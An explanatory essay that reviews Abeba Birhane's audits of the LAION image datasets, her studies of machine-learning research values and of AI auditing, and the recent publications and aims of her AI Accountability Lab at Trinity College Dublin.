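Birhane and colleagues count fourteen models, but several are versions of the same model saved at different points in training. Only three designs were available for both datasets, and the larger dataset made the problem worse in one of them, the large model. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) announced that increase and left out the decrease in the other two. It also quoted Birhane as saying that growing datasets make models "disproportionately more likely to have deeply harmful impacts". The evidence doesn't support such a general claim. Developers tend to prefer larger models, which makes the bad result more worrying, but one large model is not enough to establish a trend.

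Birhane and colleagues acknowledge this more openly in the papers. They write that anyone could easily reverse the results by choosing different labels, a different wording or a smaller model, and that they simply followed the standard procedure. "Human being" is an especially odd label because hardly anybody captions a portrait that way, so when a model picks another label, the result may reflect how people write captions more than what the model has learned about who is human.

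Every model they tested, whichever dataset it was trained on, was more likely to label Black and Latino people "criminal" than white and Asian people. The models chose from the same eight captions for everyone, so the odd wording can't easily explain the gap. This is stronger evidence of racial bias than anything in the comparison of sizes.

The models hardly ever labeled people as animals, an error that made Google's photo app notorious in 2015. The 2024 paper reports scores close to zero for the animal labels but also states that the models chose those labels instead of "human being", which can't be right. *DataComp* (2023), a project that compares ways of filtering web data, also reports that its models classified faces as non-human with a probability of at most 0.1% in any group.

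Other researchers have since found better evidence that a dataset's size and contents affect bias. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied the snap judgements people make from faces, such as who looks trustworthy. The larger a CLIP model's training dataset, the more closely its pattern of biases resembled that of humans. This suggests that a model trained on more data may learn people's prejudices more accurately, even if the proportion of hateful captions stays the same.

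A more basic limit of dataset audits is that finding something bad in a dataset doesn't prove that models learn it. The project behind *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) addressed this by labelling the people in the entire dataset rather than a sample. How often men and women appeared alongside particular things in the data predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in models trained on it. An auditor who examines only the data can therefore learn a lot about a model but would still miss a good part of its bias.

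### What became of the LAION datasets

LAION took both datasets offline in December 2023, six months after the first Mozilla paper, because David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory had reported finding links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, the collection that includes LAION-2B-en. Birhane and colleagues had warned in 2021 that datasets of this kind contain images of sexual abuse. LAION released a cleaned version of LAION-5B in August 2024, but it focused on removing links to illegal images, so most of the hateful captions are probably still there.

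Birhane and colleagues could audit LAION only because it had published its data, a decision they praised while criticising the contents. In the 2023 study they also tested OpenAI's original CLIP, which labelled 13% of the faces "human being", a smaller share than the comparable model trained on LAION-400M. OpenAI has never released the pictures it used, so outside auditors cannot examine them to find out why.

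## Studies of research and auditing, and what the lab took from them

Besides auditing datasets, Birhane studied the published work of the machine-learning researchers who use them. She later studied auditors to find out why so much of their work has no visible effect. Much of the AI Accountability Lab's current work resembles these two studies more than the dataset audits.

### What machine-learning papers value

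For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers to find out what machine-learning researchers value. The papers came from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The team defined a value as any property that researchers consider desirable in their work, such as speed or novelty, and not only a moral principle.

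The six researchers went through the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and marked the values in more than 3,500 sentences. They began with a list of ethical principles from earlier work and added other values as they found them. A sentence describing a method as more accurate and faster to train than its rivals, for example, would count towards both performance and efficiency. They also recorded whether a paper mentioned a need in society or a possible harm, and who employed and funded its authors.

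Of the 100 papers, 96 mentioned performance and none mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. About two-thirds mentioned no societal need, and only 4 argued rigorously that the project would help meet one. Ninety-eight did not mention possible harm, including papers on face-swapping and on identifying people in images.

Birhane and colleagues posted a first version in June 2021 and revised it a year later. Birhane's thesis came out in between, and some of its figures are different.

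| | Thesis, 2021 | Published paper, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Values identified | 67 | 59 |
| Papers that value performance | 87% | 96% |
| Papers that mention no societal need | 71% | 68% |
| Papers that mention no possible harm | 98% | 98% |
| Papers with company authors, 2008/09 to 2018/19 | 24% to 71% | 24% to 55% |
| Papers with authors from the largest technology companies | 11% to 58% | 13% to 47% |
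| Papers with any company tie, including funding | 43% to 79% | 45% to 79% |

The shorter list of values may partly explain the higher figure for performance. Birhane and colleagues merged values that were close in meaning, and a paper counts towards a merged value if it expresses any part of it. The drop from 71% to 55% in the share of papers with company authors is harder to explain. The share with any company tie stayed at 79%, so perhaps they changed how they separated employers from funders. The published figure is safer to use, and even by that figure the share more than doubled in ten years.

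Two people marked 40% of the papers, to test how far the results depended on who was reading. In the thesis, Birhane reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.61 for the values. Kappa measures how much two readers agree beyond what luck would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two readers who each tick 14% of the boxes on a form at random will agree on about 76% of the boxes, mostly because both left them blank. If two readers who tick boxes at that rate actually agree on 87%, they beat chance by 0.11 out of a possible 0.24, so kappa is only about 0.46.

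The published results are similar. Pairs of readers agreed 87% of the time, and kappa for the values, calculated with a variant of the formula, was 0.45. Birhane and colleagues call that moderate agreement, whereas the thesis called its kappa of 0.61 substantial. Readers agreed more about societal need (0.60) and possible harm (0.79).

A moderate kappa only slightly weakens the main findings, because a reader who overlooks performance in one sentence will usually find it in another, and the readers ranked the values in a similar order. It matters more for the rarer values, where a single judgement can decide whether a paper counts.

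The choice of papers is a bigger limitation. Birhane and colleagues chose highly cited papers because they wanted influential work, and they say their results may not hold for other years or conferences. Highly cited papers seem unusual. In an automated count that the study cites, Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed found company authors on 30% of all ICML papers and 35% of all NeurIPS papers in 2019, well below the study's 55%. The newest papers in the sample also predate 2020, when NeurIPS required authors to write about the broader impact of their work. A later sample would presumably contain more mentions of harm, though an analysis cited in the thesis found that the 2020 statements leaned towards benefits.

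Birhane and colleagues also make a more ambitious claim, that researchers define these values in ways that concentrate power. Performance is their best example, because researchers usually average it over all predictions. Suppose a face-recognition system is right 99% of the time for a group that makes up 95% of the test photographs, and 80% of the time for everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 98%, and a paper could report only that figure, leaving out that the system fails one in five people from the minority.

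The argument about efficiency is weaker because the study measured what authors praised, not who benefited. Of the papers that praised efficiency, only 15% praised needing few resources, and many presented efficiency as a way to build something bigger. But a method that cuts training time by 90% is useful to a small university as well as to Google, regardless of why its inventors valued it.

The study also does not show that company money changed what researchers value. Birhane and colleagues write only that the growing company presence is "consistent with" values that centralise power. An obvious next step would be to compare papers from the same year with and without company ties, and anyone could try this because the annotations are public. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) applies the approach to a wider range of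 research and lists a comparison with funding sources as future work. Its automatic labelling may have trouble with subtler values, which Birhane and colleagues found such labelling tended to miss.

### Why many audits change little

*AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) looked at what happens after an audit. Birhane was first author, affiliated with the Mozilla Foundation and Trinity's School of Computer Science and Statistics. The paper appeared ten months before the lab began. Birhane's Trinity staff page lists a distinguished-paper award from the conference that published it.

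Birhane and her co-authors defined an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target, against stated expectations, for the purpose of accountability. This excluded papers that treat fairness purely in the abstract. They found 341 qualifying academic studies from 2018 to 2022 and compared them with the work of law firms, consultancies, journalists, civil society groups and government bodies. For each audit, they asked who wanted it, how the auditors did it and what changed afterwards.

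Academics' work often had little impact. Many researchers measured a problem, published the result and moved on. Only 14% of the abstracts about products, models and algorithms used the word "accountability". Of the abstracts about datasets, 9% used it, while 39% used "bias". Journalists had the most impact, and some activists and lawyers were also effective. Foxglove, a non-profit legal group, helped force the British authorities to abandon an algorithm that graded school-leaving exams.

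Birhane and colleagues think the difference has more to do with power and purpose than with technique. Successful auditors tended to name a company or agency and demand something specific from it. Academics rarely did, and they often lacked the access or legal authority to press such demands. A company can dismiss an outsider's results by saying the outsider never saw the real system.

Paid auditors get access to a company more easily, but the client can influence what they examine. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and defined its scope. HireVue later stopped using facial analysis, but only after campaigners had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. Critics accused the company of misrepresenting the audit. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) draws on the paper to warn of "audit-washing", in which powerful interests use an audit to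 look accountable without being so.

The Tiny Images audit fits the pattern of successful audits well, since it named a dataset, attracted press coverage and ended in the dataset's withdrawal. Birhane and colleagues cite it among the data audits with a clear result.

The comparison is unfair, though, because it sets hundreds of academic studies, many of them obscure, against organisations that the researchers picked partly for their prominence, such as ProPublica and The Markup, two news outlets known for investigating algorithms. Many newspaper investigations change nothing, and a random sample would have included some of them. Birhane and colleagues also looked for effects in audit reports and news coverage, which probably favours journalists, and they acknowledge that academic work can take years to have an effect. They explain convincingly how some audits succeed, but they can't say how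 often each kind succeeds.

Some of the successes also depended heavily on legal powers. The UK's Information Commissioner fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data, a penalty that a university team with the same evidence would have had no power to impose.

Birhane and colleagues add that audits cannot address some harms, such as the chilling effect of surveillance and the concentration of corporate power. Birhane has since published studies of both.

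### The lab's aims and their precedents

The lab opened in November 2024 with just under €1.5 million from the AI Collaborative (an initiative of the Omidyar Group) and the foundations Luminate and MacArthur. Trinity College Dublin announced that the lab would audit models and training datasets, investigate corporate capture of regulation and develop "justice-driven" ways of evaluating models. Corporate capture means that companies have enough influence to turn regulation or research towards their interests.

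The lab's interest in auditing datasets follows from Birhane's work on Tiny Images and LAION, but its interest in auditing models has only a partial precedent. At Mozilla, Birhane had tested public research models on photographs of volunteers, and in 2022 Prabhu, Birhane and John Whaley published an audit of software that crops photographs. The lab wants to examine deployed systems, especially those used on vulnerable people. One of Trinity's examples is a tool for Danish child protection services that gave inconsistent risk scores. Anyone could download LAION, but an auditor of such a tool may need confidential case records.

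The lab's aim of studying captured regulation has no clear precedent in Birhane's earlier empirical work. The values study counted researchers' ties to companies, but those ties don't show whether a company managed to weaken a law. The lab has also departed from her earlier work by commenting on proposed changes to European digital law and signing open letters about the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

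Justice-driven evaluation has a precedent in theory, but there are hardly any earlier methods for doing it. The AI Accountability Lab's *Our Work* describes an auditing framework meant to protect "the most marginalised in society", as relational ethics would require. But auditors also need some rules and tools, which relational ethics does not provide.

In June 2025 the lab won €199,978 from the European AI & Society Fund to work on this, according to the ADAPT Centre's *AI Accountability Lab Awarded €199,978 Grant to Advance Justice-Oriented AI Auditing* (2025). The framework is supposed to combine computational methods, theories of justice and existing regulation.

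### What the lab has published

Most of the work on the best-known study associated with the lab predates the lab. In 2025 *Nature* published "Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology", by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Birhane and four others, which the MacArthur Foundation credits to the lab. But an earlier version, *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023), appeared online fourteen months before the lab launched, when Birhane was at Mozilla and Trinity. The study is therefore good evidence of what Birhane brought to the lab, but it doesn't tell us much about what the lab chose to do.

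Kalluri and colleagues collected more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer-vision conference and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. They read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely, much as Birhane and colleagues had done in the values study. They found that 90% of those papers and 86% of those patents extracted data about humans, according to Nature Asia. Trinity College Dublin quotes Birhane complaining that researchers often write "object" when they mean people.

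For the full collection, they counted a patent as surveillance if it contained at least one word from a list of indicators. The number of papers cited in such patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. Much of this was growth in patented research generally:

increase in patented papers = 2,327 ÷ 664 ≈ 3.5

increase in the share cited in surveillance patents = 79% ÷ 50% ≈ 1.6

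Multiplying the two gives about 5.5, so the share did rise, but by much less than the headline suggests. The definition is also broad. Patent lawyers tend to list every conceivable use, so a patent for a camera that detects falls in a care home might count because it mentions security monitoring once. The study shows that computer vision is overwhelmingly about people, but it is less reliable evidence of how much of that work is used to watch them against their interests.

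The 2026 publications are better evidence of the lab's own choices. In *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), Harshvardhan Pandit, Birhane and colleagues examined the terms of six generative AI services, from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as an EU consumer would encounter them. They found one set of terms for Microsoft's Copilot through a web search, because none of the other Microsoft terms pages they examined linked to it. They concluded that consumers lack necessary information and take on responsibilities they cannot fulfil without breaking the terms.

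Another project scores the training data summaries that the AI Act requires from developers of general-purpose models. This extends the dataset work to developers who, unlike LAION, keep their data private, so outsiders may see only the summary.

The lab has also evaluated how AI companion apps attract and keep users, and whether this could lead to emotional dependence. Birhane's former supervisor, Anthony Ventresque, co-authored the evaluation, and the two had written about the ethics of conversational AI in 2019.

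In May, Birhane and colleagues published their study of corporate capture. They identified 27 patterns and looked for them in 100 articles published around four events: the negotiations over the AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI's control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* (2026). The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common.

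The list of patterns could be useful to regulators, but the count is hard to interpret. A company that says a rule will stifle innovation is trying to persuade a regulator, but it may fail, or may even be right. To show capture, a researcher would have to trace a particular clause through the negotiations and find out who changed it and why. The articles also came from times when companies were likely to be lobbying hard, so the count doesn't measure how common capture is at other times.

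### What explains the lab's focus

European law is the clearest influence on these projects. The project on training-data summaries could not exist without the AI Act, the study of terms examines them from an EU consumer's perspective, and the capture study draws on the negotiations over the Act. But the law explains the form of these projects better than their motive, since Birhane was already complaining about undisclosed training data in 2021.

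The funders' influence is harder to assess. The 2025 grant belongs to a programme called "Making Regulation Work", which may be why the auditing framework includes existing regulation. But the lab had announced justice-driven evaluation seven months earlier, so the grant paid for an aim the lab already had. For the original three funders, the order of events is unclear because Trinity announced their money and the lab's aims on the same day. They might have shaped those aims or chosen someone who already shared them.

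Mozilla supported Birhane during the later LAION audits, the auditing paper and the first version of the surveillance study. Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the auditing paper, was also at Mozilla. The Mozilla Foundation traces Birhane's interest in data to the doctorate, so that interest probably didn't come from Mozilla. The values study was public nine months before the fellowship began.

The success of the audits probably helped Birhane get a lab. Research Ireland presents the withdrawal of Tiny Images as the start of a path that led there. That success explains less about what the lab does, because none of the five publications that the AI Accountability Lab lists as recent involves counting what a training dataset contains.

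The evidence that the PhD's theory influenced the lab is mostly resemblance. The lab's concern for marginalised people resembles relational ethics, which is probably not a coincidence, since Birhane developed that theory and directs the lab. However, the lab's description of its auditing framework doesn't name relational ethics as a source. The PhD's argument that nobody can precisely predict people is even less visible in the lab's current projects.

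The evidence that a method carried over is firmer. The values, surveillance and capture studies all involved sorting the contents of one or two hundred documents into categories, and William Agnew worked with Birhane on all three. The new interest in consumer and data law may owe more to Pandit, a specialist in data-protection compliance who is an author of all five recent publications, while Birhane is an author of four.
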